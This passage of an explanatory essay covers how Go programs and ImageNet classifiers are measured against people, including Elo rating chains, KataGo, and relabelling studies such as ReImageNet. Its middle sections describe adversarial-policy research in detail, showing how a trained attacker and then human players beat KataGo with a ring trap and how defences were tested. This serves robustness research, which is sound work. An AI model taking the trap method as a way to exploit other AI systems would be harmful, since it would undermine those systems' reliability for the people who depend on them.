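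In December 2017, AlphaZero used the same approach for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero, even though it no longer relied on rotations and reflections of the Go board. Hassabis says that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong, as earlier programs had needed a different design for each game.

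### Human moves and ImageNet labels

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human moves, and tested both networks on games by professionals. The imitation network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of self-play training. But AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the imitation network.

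If researchers had scored Go programs as they scored image classifiers, using professionals' moves as the correct answers, the weaker program would have scored higher than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. Some of AlphaGo Zero's moves that would have been marked wrong were probably better than the professionals'. AlphaGo Zero learned standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Beginners learn ladders, a capturing sequence, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

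Silver and colleagues argue that expert data can limit what a program learns. They could remove that limit in Go because AlphaGo Zero could generate millions of games and score each one correctly. ImageNet classifiers had no such source of correct answers. Even after their error rates fell below Karpathy's, they were still trained and tested on labels that people had checked.

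## Measuring Go programs after people could no longer win, 2017 to 2026

By the end of 2017 the best Go programs beat professionals almost every time, so matches against people could no longer show which of two programs was stronger. The programs kept improving. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In 2024 it was still the strongest open-source Go program. Professionals practise against it and use it to analyse their games, but they almost never beat it in ordinary play. Its ratings come from games against other programs.

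### Ratings without human opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, placed the 2022 version of KataGo on the human rating scale by linking it to human players through a chain of games. They started from professionals' Elo ratings published by Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, in which the best player had 3,845 points. They linked people to programs through ELF OpenGo, a program modelled on AlphaZero that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of its games against the best player, and so rated it 400 points higher.

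All the other steps compare programs with programs. The table counts search in visits, the number of positions a program examines before each move.

| Program | Visits per move | How the rating follows | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early version | 80,000 | 400 above the best person | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version | 80,000 | 150 above the early version | 4,395 |
| KataGo, 2019 | 80,000 | about equal to ELF OpenGo | 4,395 |
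| KataGo, 2019 | 1,600 | 834 lower with less search | 3,561 |
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 823 lower, from 27 wins in 3,200 games | 2,738 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 512 | 1,762 higher with search | 4,500 |

The first step is the weakest. Winning all 20 games is compatible with a true winning chance as low as 83%, which would mean a lead of 277 points instead of 400. Two of the four opponents also ranked only 23rd and 30th in the world. An error in this step shifts every rating in the table by the same amount, but subtracting 123 points from KataGo's 4,500 would still leave it more than 500 points above the best human player.

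Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, extended the chain to later versions of KataGo. One of their programs had a rating of about 5,017 with 4,096 visits, when the highest rating any person had ever reached was 3,877. The gap is 1,140 points, so the person's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(1,140/400)) = 1 / (1 + 708), or about 0.0014

That is roughly one win in 700 games. Playing one game a day, the person would wait about two years for a win.

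No practical match could check this figure, since the person would have an 87% chance of winning none of 100 games. The rating of 5,017 also comes from games between versions of KataGo, and Silver and colleagues had found that such ratings are too high. The person's real chances may therefore be much better than one in 700, though hardly good enough to make the contest close.

Wang and colleagues tried several chains to estimate the strength of a private copy of AlphaZero, and the results show how far a chain can mislead. The copy ran with 800 visits and had never played a person. Connecting it to people through the program Pachi gave a rating of 3,813 or 3,419, depending on the version of Pachi. Connecting it through GNU Go, a much weaker program, gave 3,174. At 3,813, it would have been nearly an even match for the world's best player, but at 3,174 it would have scored only about two points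 in 100 games against that player.

### Handicaps and lost points

Handicap games make the results less one-sided. If a few extra stones raise a person's chance of winning to about half, 100 games are enough to measure the remaining difference to within about 70 rating points. Tseng and colleagues put one of their programs on KGS, an online Go server, where it usually gave its human opponents one to six stones. It played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place. Few strong professionals play on KGS, so the result mainly measures the program's lead over good amateurs. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional given nine stones would beat any person or program almost every time, so the gap for professionals must be smaller than nine stones.

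A handicap also changes what the game tests, because the program starts far behind. A program good at keeping a lead may be bad at recovering from a deficit. AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves after falling behind in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. KataGo's normal training includes some handicap games, which should help, but the number of stones it can give still depends partly on how well it plays from a losing position.

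Another approach is to grade the moves and ignore the result. KataGo estimates a player's chance of winning and lead in points. If its preferred move would leave Black 3 points ahead and Black plays a move that leaves a lead of 1 point, Black has lost 2 points. The average loss per move is a measure of playing strength, and one game provides a hundred or more moves to grade for each player, compared with a single win or loss.

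However, a player's main aim is to win, not to maximise points. A player who is 30 points ahead may choose a safe move that loses 5 points and barely affects the chance of winning. Measured by points lost, this move would be a serious mistake, and AlphaGo would score worse for its habit of winning by small margins. Measuring the lost chance of winning avoids that problem, but real mistakes then hardly count once the game is decided.

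Such estimates can change the accepted account of a game. The professional An Younggil had thought control of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee changed hands several times. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, ran KataGo on the same game with 500 visits per position. KataGo estimated that AlphaGo's chance of winning rose most at move 50 and that AlphaGo kept a decisive advantage from then on. KataGo is much stronger than An, so its estimates are probably more accurate.

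### Programs as judges of human play

Once a program could grade moves better than any professional, researchers could measure how human play had changed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where they expected players to learn most from programs. For each move they calculated

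quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's choice would give Black a 55% chance of winning and Black's own move gives 51%, the quality is 96.

After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. After superhuman programs arrived, the typical move was better by about 0.6 percentage points of win probability. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points on each would add up to about 18 points, enough to turn an even game into one with a 68% chance of winning.

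Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' openings, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves where memory would help little. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every sequence in the database, yet moves 21 to 50 had also improved. Players also improved on moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, and on replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These results make it unlikely that memorised openings explain all of the gain, though they may explain part of it.

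Shin and colleagues also suggest that the programs helped by encouraging players to try new moves. In each game they identified the first move that made the sequence different from all earlier games. After 2016, this move came earlier in the game, and its quality improved by about 0.5 points more than that of other moves. But because it is only one of the 60 moves, its extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average, so nearly all of the measured gain came from the other moves. Experimenting more may still have helped players understand the game better, but the figures do not show that.

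There is also no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. The timing still makes the programs by far the most likely cause of the improvement, since nothing similar had happened in the previous 66 years. KataGo's scores may also favor players simply because they imitate its style. This matters less than it would if KataGo were only slightly better than the players it scores, because the moves it rates highly win games against them.

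Cerioli and colleagues studied the style of professional play up to 2026, using a quantity they call strategic tension. KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each point of the board. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point and see how the estimates change for each group of stones and each contested area. Two places are strongly linked if their estimates change together, though distance weakens the link. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a player cannot settle one fight without affecting several others.

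Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has remained high since. The sample includes about 150 games from each four-year period, mostly from tournaments with long time limits. Players getting stronger cannot explain the change, because among amateurs tension falls as skill rises. Beginners' games have the most tension because beginners start many small fights and leave them unresolved.

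Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from programs and note that it began soon after Monte Carlo tree search appeared. That explanation is doubtful for the early years, because in 2008 programs still needed seven to nine handicap stones to beat a professional, so professionals had little reason to copy them. If something else started the trend, it may also have contributed to the later increase. The peak just after AlphaGo's victory is consistent with the programs' influence, and the number of stones captured in professionals' games has also moved closer to the number in programs' games.

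Professionals still handle these positions less well than programs do. In games that were still close, the professionals' error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while the programs' error rate seemed to stay low.

### A beginner that beats KataGo

All these measures rely on KataGo to judge positions correctly. To find positions that KataGo misjudges, Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player meant only to beat one particular opponent. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

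The attacker started from random play, so it would have lost every game against a full-strength KataGo and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while the official scoring still favoured the attacker. This worked almost every time against KataGo without search, but seldom when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe, and trained a second attacker.

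The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo using 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best professionals. With ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that loss rate runs from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took no more than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

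Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on KGS and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

### How the trap works

A player captures connected stones together, so losing a large group can decide the game. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a ring, which the attacker then gradually surrounds. KataGo could easily save its stones, for instance by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. The attacker then captures the ring and wins.

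In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. The attacker began its small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person who had played for a few months might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

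The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu suggested that its network had learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on these shapes. Self-play would seldom correct such a rule, because an opponent using the same rule would also judge the ring safe and rarely attack it.

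More search helps KataGo avoid these traps but does not fully protect it. The researchers selected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing move. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained attacker set deeper traps, in which KataGo made the decisive mistake more moves before the capture. In five positions from the attacker's games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

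People who know this weakness can set the same trap and win. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo program on KGS, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, the same handicap MoGo had needed to beat a professional in 2008. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players used the trap to beat several more programs.

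### When no set of ratings fits

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals and would beat any beginner, yet beginners beat the attacker. Go now had a real counterpart to Burden's imagined chess program, which defeated a champion but lost to an amateur.

The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's. But KataGo should be rated far above a beginner, and the beginner above the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can meet all three conditions, because the attacker would have to be rated below itself.

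A rating program would still assign the ratings that best fit the results, even if the fit was poor. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 97 games out of 100. The three records are equally good, so the best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is wrong by 47 percentage points. If some pairs played more games than others, the ratings would depend heavily on which pairs played most.

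Theorists had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger. This may be true among players who are all trying to play well. If so, the chain of ratings from professionals to KataGo is still a reasonable guide to games between such players. It cannot predict the result against an opponent trained to exploit KataGo.

### Three attempts at a defence

One sentence of advice is enough to protect a human beginner from the trap. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs. Wu had already introduced the first in December 2022, when he set a small share of KataGo's training games to start from positions with rings. The share rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to defend against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won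 47% of its games when that version used 4,096 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The resulting program, the one rated 5,017, reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds.

The third defence used a transformer, the design behind modern language models, instead of a convolutional network. A convolutional network passes information mainly between neighbouring points, which could explain why it misjudges a large ring. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays slightly above the best human level with 65,536 visits.

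They then trained new attackers against each program. The table gives the share of games the attackers won and the attacker's training compute as a share of the program's.

| Program | Program has 4,096 visits | Program has 65,536 visits | Attacker's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
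| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none came close to solving the problem. The May 2024 version was trained with rings for longer than the December version and still did worse, probably because it faced a more effective attacker. Another attacker might do better still, so each figure is only a minimum for how vulnerable the program is. The transformer's attacker took more computing power to train than the transformer, partly because the total includes the earlier training of the original attacker, from which it started.

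Not all the attacks used the ring. One attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo playing at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, playing as if it could take one back. That recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survived. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

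After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker. It used only 5% as much computing power as the defended program and won 81% of games when the program had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. Across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so the main obstacle is finding enough different attacks to train on. The training also made the program slightly worse at normal Go, by about 107 rating points.

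The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause. Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. On an 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues set up a ring in a position that Black was winning. The transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly estimated White's chance at less than 2%. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

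*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers, and tests them against the original kind of ring attack. Tseng and colleagues report that these networks resist the attack better than a convolutional network of similar size but are still vulnerable.

Pelrine could also copy several of the new attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to make one work against the December 2023 KataGo with 512 visits. With another, which builds a larger ring, he beat the same version on his third attempt, even though it had 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest of the defended programs to trap.

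### Average play and worst-case play

KataGo is superhuman by the usual measure, its average result against opponents who play normal Go. Its worst-case result, against the opponent best able to exploit it, is very poor. If w is the program's chance of beating a given opponent and p is how often it meets that opponent, then

average result = the sum of p × w over all opponents

worst-case result = the smallest w for any opponent

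Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against the ring attacker, which it meets once in every 1,000 games. Its average win rate is 99.8%, about 0.1 percentage points lower than it would be without the attacker, but its worst-case win rate is at most 3%.

More games against professionals would therefore have been a poor way to find the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had played it and studied its moves. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their attacker did. The same doubt applies to earlier programs. Another team trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against the private copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits. AlphaGo won 60 straight games online, but those wins could not rule out a weakness that none of its opponents knew about.

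A successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but a failed one proves very little, because a better attacker may still succeed. Only a proof that covers every possible opponent, like the one for checkers, can guarantee how a program will do in the worst case.

This standard is arguably unfair to KataGo. Every human player loses to somebody, and no person has had to face an opponent who practised against a frozen copy of them for a million games. A person who fell into the trap once or twice would learn to avoid it, whereas KataGo's network stays the same from game to game. Because of these differences, a 97% loss rate does not make KataGo a worse player than the professionals it beats.

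Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer test, which they call human robustness. An observer who knows everything about the game picks moments when a person of ordinary skill may take over from the program. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Losing to a stronger player does not count against the program, because the person could not have saved the game either. Every program they tested failed, because an amateur who took over in time would virtually always save the ring.

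## The ImageNet comparison repeated with better labels and trained people, 2019 to 2026

The 2015 claim that a classifier had beaten people on ImageNet was based on a comparison with one person, whose error rate was 5.1%. The photographs all came from one collection, and the answer key allowed only one label for each. From 2019 on, researchers collected new photographs, relabelled the old ones and trained more people to take the test.

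### New photographs from the same source

By 2019 researchers had been developing and testing classifiers on the same 50,000 validation images for years. If developers keep whatever changes raise the score on those images, the score can improve faster than the classifiers' ability to recognise objects. To check whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a second set of 10,000 test photographs, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took pictures uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals, followed the original search method and gave online workers the original instructions.

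Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 or 12 percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best classifier's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014.

With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a drop of only about one point. Tuning to the old images was a more serious possibility, but the pattern of the results makes it unlikely. Across all the classifiers, the two scores lay close to a straight line:

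new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, a loss of 12.5 points, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, a loss of 11.4. The latest classifiers lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning to the old images had caused the losses, the latest classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunity to tune them. The progress on ImageNet was therefore real, even though the scores did not carry over to new photographs.

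Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the classifiers regained almost exactly their original scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in how the two sets had been matched for difficulty, which relied on the share of workers who confirmed a photograph's label. With only a few workers per photograph, some unclear pictures get a high share by luck. After measuring the shares again and correcting for the bias, they explained all but 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

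Most of the drop therefore came from photographs that were less clear than the originals. People might have found them harder too, but only a test of people could show whether they did.

### Five trained people

Six researchers, including all four makers of ImageNetV2, ran such a test for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They began by making better labels. Over three months, three of the researchers reviewed the first guesses of 72 classifiers on 40,683 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and ImageNetV2, marking each of the 182,597 distinct guesses as right or wrong. This allowed a photograph to have several correct labels, as about 18% of the validation images did.

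The researchers then scored both people and machines by multi-label accuracy, the share of photographs for which a single guess matches any of the right answers. The typical classifier's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy, which is too strict a measure, and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy, which is too generous.

Five of the six researchers trained for about two months on validation images that were not in the test. They got immediate feedback and did extra exercises on groups they found hard, such as dogs, monkeys and insects. They also wrote a 400-page labelling guide and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about difficult cases. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13.

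The test contained 1,000 validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Labellers spent a median of 26 seconds per image, but some images took up to 40 minutes. The whole test took a median of 36 hours. The table gives multi-label accuracy.

| | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
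| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Best classifier, 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

On the original photographs, person E, the best of the five people tested, beat the best classifier by 1.8 points. A statistical test gave a 3.7% probability of a difference this large if the two were equally good. That figure understates the role of luck, because person E was picked as the best of five. On average, the five people did about as well as the best classifier.

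All five people did better than the classifier on the new photographs, by an average of five points, and chance does not plausibly explain four of the five leads. No person's accuracy was more than one point lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but the classifier's error rate rose from 4.5% to 10.4%.

Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift. This one was small because ImageNetV2 was meant to avoid any shift. More training data did not solve the problem. The best classifier, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, still lost 5.9 points, compared with 8.4 for ResNet-50.

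All five people also outscored the classifiers of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. If these five people are the standard, Microsoft's claim came about five years too early, and in 2020 it was true only for the original kind of photograph.

### Objects and animals

Whether people or machines did better depended on what the photograph showed. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 590 are objects and most of the other 410 are animals. Person C correctly named 99.1% of the objects in the original photographs and 99.8% in the new ones, while the best classifier scored 95.0% and 89.1%.

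There were only ten photographs that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers failed on the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's errors had differed in the same way in 2014.

The test had about one photograph per category, so we can estimate the scores on animals from the overall scores and the scores on objects.

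| | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, average person | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Objects, best classifier | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Animals, average person | about 90% | about 90% |
| Animals, best classifier | about 96% | about 90% |

The classifier was better than the average person at naming animals in the original photographs, but not in the new ones. The tie on the original photographs therefore depended on the large share of animals in ImageNet. If 80% of ImageNet's categories had been objects, the average person would have scored about 1.6 points higher than the classifier.

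With more study, people would probably have scored higher on animals, and the researchers did not regard their results as the best people could achieve. A test can also avoid this problem by using fewer categories. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), 50 people chose among 12 categories, and the researchers mapped the classifiers' ImageNet labels to the same 12.

### The labellers were the authors

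The five labellers all co-wrote the paper. They explained that it was difficult to get anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of images. The test therefore measured unusually motivated people who knew ImageNet well, and it gives little idea of how an ordinary person would do.

The authors also had an interest in the result, and three of them had helped write the answer key. Those three did not look at the images for six months before training began. The other two, persons D and E, had never seen the test images, and both scored higher than the best classifier.

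The review after the test is a more serious concern. The original key covered only labels that classifiers had guessed, so the labellers also had to judge the people's answers, including their own. They changed the key for 680 of the 2,000 photographs. To limit bias, they could not look up their own answers, and they mixed random guesses from classifiers in with the people's. Some favouritism may remain, but it could hardly explain the main result, because the labellers would have had to favour themselves far more on the new photographs than on the old ones.

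### When classifiers beat the old labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues replaced the labels but did not measure human accuracy. They collected possible labels for each validation image from six varied classifiers and kept the old label if all six agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each suggested object was present. The researchers combined the answers, giving less weight to less reliable people, and dropped 3,163 images left without a label.

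The old labels were then marked against the new human judgments, as if they were a classifier's guesses, and scored 90.02%. Two classifiers, BiT-L and Noisy Student, scored 90.54% and 90.55%, so both agreed with the new judgments slightly more often than the old labels did. The difference is about 240 photographs out of nearly 47,000.

Such a classifier could hardly improve its measured score just by getting better at recognising objects. A one-point gain on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

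Some of the later gains came from predicting which of several objects in a photograph the original label named. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the original label only 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, as other classifiers had with the pickelhaube.

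### ReImageNet and the highest honest score

The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, made at the Czech Technical University in Prague and described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators studied related categories together, wrote down what each category covered, and drew a box around every object they noticed. They first tried to label everything in a picture, but gave this up because the result depended on how long each annotator searched for objects a few dozen pixels wide.

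Their new labels divide the 50,000 validation images as follows.

| Valid labels | Old label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several | Right | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One | Wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | Wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | Wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the old labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs had several valid labels. The 12% includes the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, which no classifier could label correctly. Of the remaining 48,114 photographs, 4,150 (8.6%) have a wrong old label. A classifier that made no mistakes would disagree with the old labels on all 4,150, so it could score at most about 91.4% against them.

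Even this assumes that it always matched the old label when a photograph had several valid ones. If it picked one of the valid labels at random, it would match the old label on at most half of those 15,279 photographs, and its score would be about 75% at best.

EVA-02, the best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, matched about 43,940 of the old labels, a score of 91.3%. On photographs whose old label was right, it gave an acceptable answer about 42,570 times, so it matched at most that many correct labels. At least 1,370 or so of its matches must therefore have repeated mistakes in the old labels.

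EVA-02 therefore repeated at least a third of the 4,150 wrong labels. With 1,000 possible labels, so many matches are very unlikely to be coincidence. EVA-02 had probably learned the same mistakes from the training labels. In some cases, the old label may also be right and ReImageNet wrong.

Models that had not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels gained much more from the correction. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 gained 0.05 points. The correction removed more than a quarter of EVA-02's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4.

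### Why the 2014 estimate was 0.3%

Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images and found only five wrong labels. If 12% had been wrong, they should have found about 180, so luck cannot explain the difference. The choice of images cannot explain it either, because the organisers had randomly divided one pool of photographs between the test and validation sets.

The most likely explanation is that they checked whether each label looked right without comparing it with the alternatives. Tsipras and colleagues found that workers who saw labels one at a time often accepted as many as ten for a picture, even when it showed a single object. For nearly 40% of the photographs, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Workers selected far fewer labels when they had to choose between them side by side.

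A careful checker can also miss an error for lack of knowledge. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that most people would find almost identical. The ReImageNet team confirmed the error by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In 2015, other researchers working with bird experts at Cornell University estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird photographs had the wrong label.

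The new figure of 12% is also uncertain. The annotators were not experts in most of the subjects, and they saw classifiers' suggestions, which may have influenced them. They published the results before finishing a second check. They had also rewritten some category definitions, so some old labels may be wrong only under the new definitions.

A comparison of the two full relabellings gives a more cautious estimate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted 11.1% of the old labels as wrong under ReImageNet, after leaving out unsure cases, and 15.7% under the labels of Beyer and colleagues. The two sets agreed on whether the old label was right for 86% of the images. If x is the share of old labels that both reject, then

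11.1 + 15.7 − 2x = 14

so x is about 6.4%. Even if we count only the errors on which both relabellings agree, the rate is about 20 times the estimate of 2014.

### Errors in harder test sets

As classifiers approached the limit on ImageNet, researchers built harder tests, often by keeping only pictures that classifiers got wrong. This method tends to collect mislabelled pictures as well as hard ones. Guo found that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all failed on the same 1,892 validation images. About 61% of those images had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that makers of hard tests want.

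The share of wrong labels among the remaining pictures follows from a simple formula:

share wrong = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f is the share of all pictures that remain, and c is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that remain. With π at 11.1%, f at 3.8% and the result at 61%, c is about 21%. About 1.7% of the correctly labelled pictures remained, so wrongly labelled pictures were about 12 times as likely as correctly labelled ones to end up in the hard set.

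This affects some published tests much more than others. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that one classifier failed to name even after zooming in on 324 different parts of each. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, and 32% of those that Guo could check had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear photographs of single objects from them. One annotator found about 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

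Volkov and colleagues estimated labelling errors in several of these tests without relabelling them, using pictures for which two very different models gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer was wrong by the new key 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the label 11.15% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the extra 6.41% must be wrong labels. The models agreed on 6,801 pictures, which gives about 436 wrong labels among ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs. The same method gives about 2,860 for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of roughly 51,000 drawings.

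The researchers present these figures as minimums, but the assumption behind them is doubtful because two models may well make the same mistake more often on drawings or on pictures chosen to be difficult. The method would count those shared mistakes as wrong labels.

Bad labels could explain some of the original drop in scores on ImageNetV2. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reviewed the answers for every test photograph, so bad labels cannot easily explain the human lead it found. Classifiers still lost 5 to 8 points when graded against the reviewed answers.

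### The gap since 2020

The classifiers in the human comparison are now more than six years old, so their five-point deficit on new photographs may not apply to current models. Later work shows that machines still fail on some clear pictures. Guo selected 444 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had got wrong, but in which both relabellings found only the labelled object. A different group of 36 models, many trained on far more data, named 44% of these images correctly and 45% of 265 similar photographs from ImageNetV2.

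People had confirmed what these pictures show, so they were recognisable. But Guo chose them because machines found them hard, and people would also do badly on pictures chosen because people found them hard. The results therefore show that machines still have a weakness, but they don't measure how much it matters in ordinary photographs.

Toys, drawings and sculptures were difficult for GoogLeNet in 2014 and still are for some models. Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on 410 such pictures with accuracy on all photographs that had one valid label. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, did 9.8 points worse on the 410 pictures, and EVA-02 did 4.2 points worse. GPT-5.4 did only 2.3 points worse, which could be chance in a sample of that size. Learning from text as well as pictures may have helped GPT-5.4, though its overall accuracy was much lower than EVA-02's.

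Neither study gave people and models the same test, so the studies cannot show whether trained people would still beat the best models of 2026 on new photographs.

### Proving that a machine is better than its labellers

Even when all the labels come from people, researchers can look for evidence that a machine is more accurate by letting those people reconsider their answers. The ReImageNet team reports a trial of this method on difficult photographs where GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had disagreed with the annotators. In about half of the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

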